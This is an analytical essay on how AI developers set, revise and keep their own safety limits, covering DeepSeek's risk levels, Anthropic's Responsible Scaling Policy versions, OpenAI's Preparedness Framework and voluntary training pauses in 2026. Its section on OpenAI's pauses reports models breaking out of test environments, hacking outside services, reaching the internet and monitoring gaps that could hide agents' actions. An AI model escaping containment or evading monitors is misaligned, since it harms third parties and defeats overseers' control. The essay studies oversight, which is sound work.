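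Comparing a model with its rivals makes sense if the concern is the harm that a release adds, because withholding a weaker model does little good when anyone can download a stronger one. Outsiders can also check the comparison. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an earlier DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). But that was an overall figure, and DeepSeek's levels depend on each risk area.

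The standard loosens whenever any company publishes a more dangerous open-weight model, because weaker models then drop to L1. If DeepSeek itself publishes the strongest one, it loosens the standard for its own next release. A model at L1 in a few years could therefore be more dangerous than a model at L3 today. DeepSeek's record of cumulative risk might help prevent this, but only if the committee acts on it.

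DeepSeek has even more discretion over the safety margin, because it decides how large the margin must be, measures it and keeps the record. The company has acknowledged that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, an article on the Bulgarian site Actualno. It also expects to revise them as expert opinion and international agreements develop, according to Delo.ua's *DeepSeek ограничит доступ к своим самым мощным моделям ИИ из-за риска кибератак*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. 程 raises the question of how DeepSeek will quantify the margin. Without a unit or a minimum, even an outsider who saw the record could confirm only that DeepSeek had written down a margin, not whether it was large enough.

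On 4 December the document disappeared from DeepSeek's website, according to 观察者网, which published screenshots of the page from both days and worked from a copy that users had saved. DeepSeek does not appear to have explained the removal. No other outlet seems to have reported it, so it needs confirmation. DeepSeek may have taken the summary down to correct it, or because it changed its mind about the policy. For now, anyone who wants to hold the company to its levels cannot be sure they are in force.

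### Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic's February 2026 decision on Claude Opus 4.6 concerned automated AI research rather than misuse by customers, but the company had the same difficulty ruling out a capability. The relevant threshold, AI R&D-4, is roughly the ability to do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a model that pursues misaligned goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, though it was uncomfortable with how subjective such assessments had become.

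Anthropic did similar work anyway. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February. This precaution was sensible because it made the company examine some of the same dangers even if its determination was wrong. But Anthropic chose the precaution itself, and it also judges whether a model "clearly" exceeds another.

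By contrast, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it could not rule out that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It later classed the model as Critical, which triggered the framework's requirement for safeguards during development. OpenAI has also paused internal training to meet its safety standards, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

So the two companies expressed similar doubts but classified their models in opposite ways. Both may have been right, since they were judging different abilities on different evidence. Still, an outsider who knew only that a developer was struggling to rule out that its model had crossed a threshold could not have predicted what the developer would decide.

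The Astra decision is evidence against the view that companies always resolve doubt in their own favour, since a lower classification would have given OpenAI fewer duties under its own rules. OpenAI may have acted partly because calling a model critically capable also advertises it, but it still took on the stricter requirements.

### How many dangerous models get through

A check that works most of the time can still fail over many releases. Suppose, as an invented example, that developers release 40 models over a few years if their checks find nothing wrong, and that 5% of the models are too dangerous to release. That makes two dangerous models on average. If the checks miss 30% of dangerous models, the expected number that get through is

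40 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.6

Now suppose the developers are racing each other, and under time pressure their checks miss 50%. The expected number rises to 1.

The chance that at least one dangerous model gets through is easier to interpret. If each model has an independent 5% chance of being dangerous and m is the share of dangerous models that the checks miss, this chance is

1 − (1 − 0.05m)⁴⁰

Even without time pressure, checks that catch 70% of dangerous models leave about a 45% chance of a bad release, and checks that catch half leave about a 64% chance.

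The example also shows how much we can infer from a pass. Suppose the checks wrongly flag 10% of the 38 harmless models. On average, 34.2 harmless models and 0.6 dangerous ones pass. A model that passes therefore has a 1.7% chance of being dangerous, down from 5%. That is a useful reduction of about two thirds, but some risk remains.

Developers can miss fewer dangerous models by treating doubtful test results as signs of danger. If they then missed only 10% of dangerous models but wrongly flagged 30% of harmless ones, the chance of at least one dangerous release would fall to about 18%. They would also hold back about eleven harmless models instead of four. Developers would lose the sales from those models, while other people would bear most of the harm from a miss, so developers could strike the wrong balance even if their staff read every test honestly.

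Nobody knows how often these checks are wrong. A developer cannot simply count the dangerous models it missed, because a dangerous model that has not yet caused harm looks much like a safe one. Developers that use similar tests will also share blind spots, so their checks will probably tend to fail together.

### The case for the developer's judgement

Saturated tests are a good reason to leave room for judgement. If every new model gets full marks on a benchmark, a rule tied to that benchmark can't distinguish between them, so someone has to notice and find a harder test. The developer can usually do this sooner than a regulator. In Anthropic's account of its first year, the replacement tasks gave better evidence than the placeholders, and the three extra days produced better evaluations. A regulator that insisted on exact compliance with the policy might have received its results on time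 but learned less from them.

Employees also know things about a model that test scores do not capture. Researchers who use it every day learn where it fails, know which techniques have improved similar models, and can examine how it works internally. Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* points out that outside researchers often have only limited access to the internal mechanisms of closed models, although they can study open-weight models more thoroughly.

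Perhaps the strongest defence of the developer's own check is that an executive can hold back a model because an experienced red-teamer feels uneasy about it, while a regulator would usually need evidence that could survive an appeal. When tests are inconclusive, the executive's freedom can protect the public better than a rule that requires proof of danger.

These are good reasons to let insiders run the tests and to take their opinions seriously, but weaker reasons to keep the evidence from everyone else. The people who know a model best may have spent a year building it and may own shares in the company. A red-teamer with concerns can also be overcautious, or can be overruled by a manager who has a launch date to meet. If the company keeps no record of the disagreement, nobody can later determine who was right.

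### Making the check verifiable

An outsider can verify a check only if the developer has written down what it planned, what it found and the reasons for its decision. Before testing, the developer has to record which tests it will run, how much time and computing power it will use to draw out the model's abilities, and which results would mean the model has crossed the threshold. Medical researchers similarly register their trials in advance so that they can't pick whichever outcome looks best. In the hypothetical trial with 40 novices, the company would have had to say beforehand how large a gap it would treat as meaningful, and to recruit enough people to detect it.

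The developer would then keep the full results, including those of tests it abandoned, and note which safeguards were switched on. The sample safety framework in METR (2025) has sections on qualified evaluation teams, adequate resources and record keeping. These matter because an outsider who reads that a model failed a task needs to know whether the testers spent an hour on it or a month.

After the decision, the developer would publish its reasons and any serious doubts. DeepSeek's policy requires part of this. According to 程, each model card, the document that accompanies a release, has to confirm that the company assessed the model under the policy, summarise the results, including any from outside evaluators, and give the reasons for the release. Readers could then see whether DeepSeek claimed to have done the check and criticise its reasoning. To confirm the results, they would need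 to repeat at least some of the tests.

Outside evaluators can do that, though their access and independence vary. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate a version of V4 Pro, and Concordia published its assessment on 25 November. A commissioned evaluator can negotiate better access but may hope for more work from the same company. Fangcun took no funding, free computing or special access from DeepSeek. It had less reason to please the company but could test its model only through the public interface, with the same access as any customer.

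Most developers seem to be a long way from this standard. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies and found published safety test results for only 3.6% of them, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of twelve better-documented developers, found commitments so vague that readers would struggle to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its word. Much of the improvement would not require new science, however, because a company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%, three times the current median.

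Developers do have to keep some details secret. The questions in a bioweapons test might help an attacker, and published questions may end up in the training data of later models. A company could show such material to an outside evaluator in confidence. It could also use the tamper-proof records that experts discussed in London for its test plan. It would publish only a cryptographic fingerprint of the plan, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text.

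## How developers have changed their own limits

A company can keep perfect records of its tests and still escape a limit by rewriting it. Sometimes it should rewrite the limit, because the oldest safety frameworks date from 2023, when companies were guessing at how models would develop and which tests would work. Companies tend to describe a revision as learning from experience, whether it corrects a badly drawn limit or loosens one that nobody objected to until a model came close to it.

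### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each stricter than the last. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time and ASL-3 to models that could, for example, help someone make a dangerous weapon. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more.

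Anthropic also promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for them, according to a passage the blogger thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the website of the research organisation GovAI, traces how an exception in Anthropic's policy grew. Under the first version, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The second version, of October 2024, made the exception much easier to use. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. If it did, it would also make the case for regulation to the US government.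 Anthropic's changelog describes the changes in that version that the company considered most notable, and the wider exception isn't among them.

Many of the changes that Anthropic listed for version 2.0 replaced specific requirements with general ones. Instead of fixing tests in advance, Anthropic required an argument that each model was far enough from the thresholds. A model able to copy itself and survive without help would have automatically triggered stricter safeguards under version 1.0, but it triggered more testing under version 2.0 because Anthropic had concluded that this ability, at the level it originally had in mind, did not warrant ASL-3. Version 2.0 was stricter in places, since it added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI research and required written reports on capabilities and safeguards.

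Version 2.1, which followed on 31 March 2025, added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. It also dropped Anthropic's promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below, which was meant to ensure that it always knew where the next stopping point was. Anthropic now thought this added needless complexity, because dangerous abilities don't come grouped in neat levels. In May it activated the ASL-3 safeguards, about when the promise would have required it to have tests for ASL-4. Anthropic disclosed in the changelog that it had dropped the promise, but left this out of the summary of version 2.1 on its policy page.

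Version 2.2, dated 14 May 2025, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard by amending a footnote. The standard had required protection against all insiders except those who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state. Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so it could meet the standard even if a skilled employee could steal the weights. It argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft, and that few employees could carry out such a theft anyway. The argument has some force, although one employee who posted stolen weights online would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model.

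Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic describes this version's governance commitments as similar to the earlier ones. The company must publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice. Its policy page gives the effective date of each revision from 2.0 to 3.3. DeepSeek seems to have offered less than this when its policy summary disappeared from its website.

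### What replaced the pause

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. It kept its existing ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors did. It had planned stricter safeguards for later models, such as security strong enough to stop state-backed groups from stealing model weights, but turned these into recommendations for the whole industry.

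Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from a high level of protection and could lower it if competitors did not match it. Under the new one, it starts from a lower level and raises it only if competitors raise theirs or Anthropic has a clear lead. The two policies might lead to the same level of protection, but if Anthropic can't tell what its competitors are doing, the strict safeguards now stay off, whereas the old policy kept them in force.

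An appendix to the policy lists the promises Anthropic still makes in view of its competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has built or is about to build such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
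- **Competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will match or exceed their protection and delay until it can.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt a significantly better measure at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

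Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies if even one close competitor has weak safeguards, which may well be the most likely situation. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know which case applies and will have to use its judgement.

The rewrite also removed AI R&D-4, a threshold that Anthropic had found it hard to rule out Claude Opus 4.6 having reached two weeks earlier. Version 3.0 had a single, higher threshold for automated research, roughly the old AI R&D-5, and did not require Anthropic to write an affirmative case. Some of the same analysis may still appear in the new risk reports, and Anthropic added a separate category for sabotage by AI systems. Anthropic also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the policy, and Williams and Freund found no explanation for that.

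In exchange, Anthropic promised risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. It keeps an archive of goals it has completed or significantly changed, with their original wording. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), one goal, with a target date of January 2027, was to find ways around its chemical and biological filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. Anthropic recorded the goal as complete on 6 October 2026, after comparing its automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. Readers can check the claim against the original goal, but they have to rely on Anthropic's own account of the comparison.

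The next revisions were smaller. Some readers had found the new research threshold ambiguous, so in version 3.1, of April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant AI doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. This was the higher bar, since progress also depends on computing power and researchers' productivity would probably double sooner. Anthropic also said that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. Version 3.2 tightened outside review by giving the trust a say in it. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", a reason that could apply to either a stricter or a looser threshold. Version 3.4 followed on 8 July.

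### Karnofsky's reasons

Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, led the work on version 3.0. He argues first that a company that pauses alone may leave the world less safe. Some developers close behind would treat the pause as an opportunity, and would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also doesn't think the pause would work as a warning, because he expects that people in the present political climate would consider the company deluded. He compares the situation to a race, in which the leader can credibly propose a draw but someone who has dropped out can't.

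Anthropic's experience with biology supports part of this. Its models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. A company that stopped on evidence like this would struggle to persuade others to stop too.

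Karnofsky also believes that rigid promises distorted the company's work. Staff understood the next safety levels to require protection against state-backed hackers, and management thought models might well reach those levels within two years. He saw no way to build such protection in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or prioritising security so heavily that the effect would be similar. Everyone at the company therefore had a reason to conclude that a model had not reached the threshold. He thinks people will assess risk more honestly if an unwelcome answer does not automatically stop the business.

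He contrasts this with ASL-3, which he regards as a partial success. Anthropic needed filters that were hard to bypass, and the policy made departments with other priorities cooperate on them. He concludes from this that a promise works best when it is ambitious but achievable. He thinks a company pausing alone might be right in some future circumstances, but has little confidence that anyone could specify them well in advance. Amodei takes a similar position in his November 2026 essay. He calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, argues that the industry must nevertheless slow down, and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

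Anthropic's argument against pausing alone holds only if its presence at the frontier prevents more harm than its own models add, which outsiders can't easily judge. Any developer that considers itself more careful than its nearest rival can make the same argument, however dangerous its models become. Anthropic conceded in version 3.0 of its policy that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless competitors continued, "has not yet arisen". It changed the policy because it thought that situation was likely.

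### The people who relied on the promise

Critics of version 3.0 mostly object to how Anthropic presented the earlier versions. Oliver Habryka, a well-known figure in AI safety circles, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast. Thezvi reproduces an exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read the policy. After the rewrite, Hubinger said he had claimed only that the lines were clear, not that they would never change.

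His two statements are consistent, but a listener could easily have taken the first as a stronger promise than it was. In thezvi's view, Anthropic benefited from that impression and should accept the consequences of having created it. People who worried about the company's role in speeding up AI were more willing to accept it, or to work there, because they believed it would stop if it had to. This is close to the problem Kydland and Prescott described.

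Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to keep the promise. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but also thought people who break promises should be held accountable. Thezvi preferred that Anthropic change the policy openly rather than break it silently later or amend it just before a release. He still expects the episode to make other companies and governments less willing to trust AI developers' commitments.

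Karnofsky accepts that the original policy gave too strong an impression of a unilateral commitment, and wishes it had not. He also says he has seen little concrete evidence of who promised what to whom, or of who made important plans based on those promises. Much of the evidence is people's memories of private conversations, which outsiders can't check, but the sentence about pausing and the exception were both public.

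Williams and Freund started out mostly against the change and became more favourable as they studied it. They think Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks without the commitment, because breaking a public promise would have drawn much more scrutiny than publishing a report that admits the risk. A pause might also have persuaded others that the danger was serious. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the exception had always made the promise conditional. They would rather the company admit what it won't do than keep the promise and use the exception, which would give it an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

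They still think Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval for deploying models above a certain capability. Neither promise would have depended on competitors. Their worry about imitation is also reasonable, since many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and could now copy the weaker promise without the reports that came with it.

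### The threshold in November 2026

Within nine months of the rewrite, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for automated research, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The disclosure appeared on 10 November 2026 in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing. Anthropic based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The system card for its newest model, dated 9 November, put that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

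By November the definition had changed again. Version 3.0 covered only a particular model that could compress two years of progress into one. The new wording also covered a doubling in the pace of progress across models, whether Anthropic had observed it or only expected it. This stricter definition was sensible, because by the time a company's benchmarks show the acceleration, the company has already done the research that caused it.

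But crossing the line now obliges Anthropic to do much less. Under the old policy, staff expected a model at roughly this level to require protection against state-backed hackers, or else a pause. Under the new one, such protection is a recommendation for the industry, and the company itself plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic tests of how its models behave, and risk reports with outside review. Anthropic therefore declared the threshold met earlier than the old wording might have required, as Karnofsky had hoped, but the declaration did not lead to a pause.

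### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI would deploy a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. In April 2025, it replaced this rule with High and Critical thresholds and an assessment of whether the safeguards were sufficient. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk under the framework and left it to other policies.

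Under the same revision, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets four conditions for this. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risk has changed. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

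OpenAI's clause is stricter in one respect than the exception in Anthropic's version 2.0, which applied as soon as a rival was about to pass a threshold. OpenAI's applies only after a rival has released a model, which outsiders can see, and OpenAI has committed to acknowledging any adjustment it makes. But whether the rival's safeguards are comparable is a matter of opinion, and OpenAI decides. If every careful company adopted such a clause, they could all weaken their safeguards until they were only slightly stronger than those of the least careful company. DeepSeek's levels have a similar weakness.

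The clause loosened the framework by giving OpenAI a permission it had not written down before. The company's leadership decides on changes to the framework, as it does on releases, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI announced the new version when it published it, so outsiders could not comment on a draft.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced another rewrite of its rules. The same month, it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A company in that position has just learned a great deal about where its rules fail, but it also has an unusually strong reason to want easier ones. The most relevant comparison is therefore between the duties attached to the Critical level before and after the rewrite.

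### Google DeepMind's revisions

Google DeepMind has changed its limits less dramatically, partly because it promised less at first. It published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. It announced each revision when it published the text, and it didn't need any outside body's agreement.

In its February revision, the company recommended a level of security for each Critical Capability Level and added an approach to models that might deliberately deceive people. It also warned that its adoption of these protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic took much the same position a year later, but drew far more criticism because it had to withdraw a stronger promise.

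In September, Google DeepMind added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation to its safety framework and extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research. On balance, its revisions have expanded the risks and reviews the framework covers, but the company can still decide how far to restrict itself if other developers don't do the same.

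### Correcting a line or moving it

A revision is probably a correction if the company would have made it even if no model had been close to the limit, and can point to something it learned that shows the old limit was wrong. The longer interval between tests in version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy meets both conditions fairly easily, because rushed tests had produced worse evidence and anyone could follow the reasoning.

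The footnote in version 2.2 does worse, because Anthropic could have given the same reasons for it a year earlier. Those reasons rest on the kinds of attack it feared, not on a recent discovery, but it gave them in the month it activated the standard. Convenience seems the more likely explanation, though the timing doesn't prove it, since people often look hard at a rule only when they have to apply it.

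Version 3.0 is harder to classify because the two sides disagree about what the old line was for. If it was meant to stop Anthropic when adequate safeguards proved out of reach, then their being out of reach was no reason to change it, because Anthropic had written the pause for that case. If it was meant to reduce the risk from the whole industry, it was badly drawn from the beginning, provided Karnofsky is right about how competitors would react. The removal of AI R&D-4 looks more like a change made for convenience, since Anthropic dropped the line just as it was becoming hard to show that its models were below it. A defender could answer that a line is badly drawn if nobody can measure whether a model has crossed it.

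Outsiders can usually work out what changed, with some effort. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0, which contained most of the important changes. Someone who relied on its summaries would have missed the wider exception introduced in 2024 and the promise dropped in March 2025.

To find out why a company changed a line, outsiders need evidence that the company normally keeps private, especially how close its unreleased models were to the line at the time. The dispute about Anthropic's August 2026 risk report illustrates why this evidence matters. Anthropic said publicly that its progress had accelerated by "less than a factor of 2", the level of its threshold. METR had access to a private version of the report and other internal data. It calculated from the private figures that the factor was 1.97, as Zinner recounts, and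 thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

Readers of the public report could not have known how close the decision was. Even METR's account leaves out much of the evidence, because Anthropic had the right to redact it. Sam McCandlish, a founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and might help other developers go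 faster. METR was reviewing a risk assessment, not a change to a limit, but both concerns are legitimate and would apply equally to the evidence behind such a change. None of the three companies has promised to let an outside evaluator see how near its models are to a limit before it changes that limit.

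## Whether developers keep to their limits when it is costly

Even if a company never rewrites a limit, the limit can still fail if the company ignores it when following it would hurt its business. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models or training runs that they could have gone ahead with. It matters whether a written limit required this or management chose it, because managers can end a voluntary pause when they choose.

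### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, along with four other services. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (18 August 2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, on the latest models OpenAI intended to deploy. The company used the time to look for weaknesses in its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller runs continued.

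The August pause came close to a written limit. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* links it to the hacking and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, where the halt clause in OpenAI's framework applies. But OpenAI says it paused under a broader promise to slow down or stop whenever it finds that proceeding "would pose an unacceptable safety risk". OpenAI decides which risks are unacceptable, so this promise doesn't force a pause at any particular point. The threshold may have made management more willing to stop, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have paused without it.

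OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after it stopped, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws and found no easy way for agents to get online while hiding their activity from its monitors.

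OpenAI attributed this pause to the incident rather than to a capability threshold, and told the public that training had resumed only on 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, had described weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI therefore decided for itself when to stop, what to repair and when the repairs were good enough.

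On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI also shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it needed to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. This is fairly good evidence that employees can stop a launch. However, OpenAI does not seem to have named a threshold the model crossed, or a test it would have to pass before the company reconsidered.

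### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote on X that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post that is mostly hostile to Anthropic. In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed a stronger model, Model 2, which it had no current plans to release outside the company. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of this model than in those of earlier models, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Having no current plans to release Model 2 does not commit Anthropic to withholding it, and companies also keep models in-house for commercial reasons.

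On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to Scripps News. Tech Trenches describes the hold as applying to some newer models until the company's misuse classifiers improve. Anthropic had already released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

The hold on releases may be connected to a written limit, Anthropic's promise to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. If its filters could not protect a new model to that standard, releasing the model might break the promise. But Amodei describes the steps Anthropic has taken as "voluntary and unilateral", which suggests that management did not think the policy required them.

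Amodei also announced that Anthropic, which had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November, would now wait until January at the earliest, a delay of six weeks or more. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. The company has reassigned dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, and is moving more than 100 others, according to Daily Sabah. It is also setting up restricted computing clusters, which should make its designs harder to steal. Amodei says the company will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the progress by January.

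Anthropic's management clearly chose to wait in this case. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from the essay in which Amodei writes that Anthropic "recently decided" to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. No incident prompted the decision. In February, Anthropic had dropped its general commitment to pause, and the promises that replaced it don't seem to fit this case. One of them requires a delay when Anthropic has a significant lead, but Amodei also writes in the passage that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

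Finally, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei calls the wait experimental. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt, which could be a problem because some of that work may also make models more capable. A technique for getting a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it safer but may also make it better at research. Writing the limit down in advance is better than improvising a pause, but the company itself decides which models advance the frontier and which projects count as safety work.

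Outsiders have little means of checking these dates. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one group of models and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. A stronger reason to believe in the delay is that Anthropic disclosed it before the essay, in a prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Tech Trenches reports that on 26 October the company told investors it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". This supports the claim that Anthropic postponed something, but it doesn't let outsiders verify the original date or judge whether the security work justified the wait.

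### What the restraint cost

Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks his group's model somewhat understates the effect. The two claims are compatible because a delay in one training run can lose a company sales or prestige while its researchers keep improving other models, so the technology slows down much less than the launch.

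Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. These are medians from a speculative model, but they suggest that a modest rule applied repeatedly could slow development more than a single well-publicised pause.

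Neither company has put a figure on its losses. Amodei mentions "costly delays" in launching models internally and commercially, and Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Both companies kept selling their existing models. Delaying a launch by a few weeks costs much less than withdrawing a product that customers already pay for, and the 2026 record contains no example of such a withdrawal.

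On the day Amodei published his essay, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At most part of that rise can be credited to the delay. The shares had already gained about 11% on the previous trading day, as investors waited for the index provider MSCI to add the company to its benchmarks, which would require funds that track them to buy the stock, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026). CFi.CN's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026) adds that several banks had just recommended the shares, and that the essay eased some investors' concerns. Investors who had read the prospectus had also known about the delay since October. The rise can't show that restraint is profitable, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that investors will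 severely punish any company that slows down.

Amodei argues that restraint can bring commercial rewards. When recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies then become much more interested in the practice, he writes, and customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this a "Race to the Top". This is a serious argument for leaving companies some discretion, because a developer competing for scarce researchers may adopt a good practice years before any legislature requires it.

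The mechanism works best for practices that recruits can see and that don't threaten the company's position. A long pause is a harder case. In August, an analyst who uses the name ChrisGPT told Axios that Anthropic would most likely reach artificial general intelligence first if the other leading companies slowed down and it did not pause internally. When some companies hold back, the reward for the one that continues can grow. In *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a participant imagines Anthropic losing perhaps $2 billion of its value a day during a pause, and expects that it would try the cheapest fixes first. The figure is invented, but losses on that scale would put much more pressure on the company than anything visible in November.

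### How much a voluntary pause tells outsiders

The pauses of 2026 show that a leading developer can stop important work at short notice and survive. They are good evidence against the claim, sometimes made by executives, that competition makes slowing down impossible. They are weaker evidence about how the same companies would behave if the stakes were higher.

Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to put safety first or to care only about profit. The company then takes a short pause that costs little and improves its reputation. If a company that puts safety first would do this 90% of the time and a company that cares only about profit would do it 60% of the time, the odds that this company puts safety first rise from 1:1 to

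0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5

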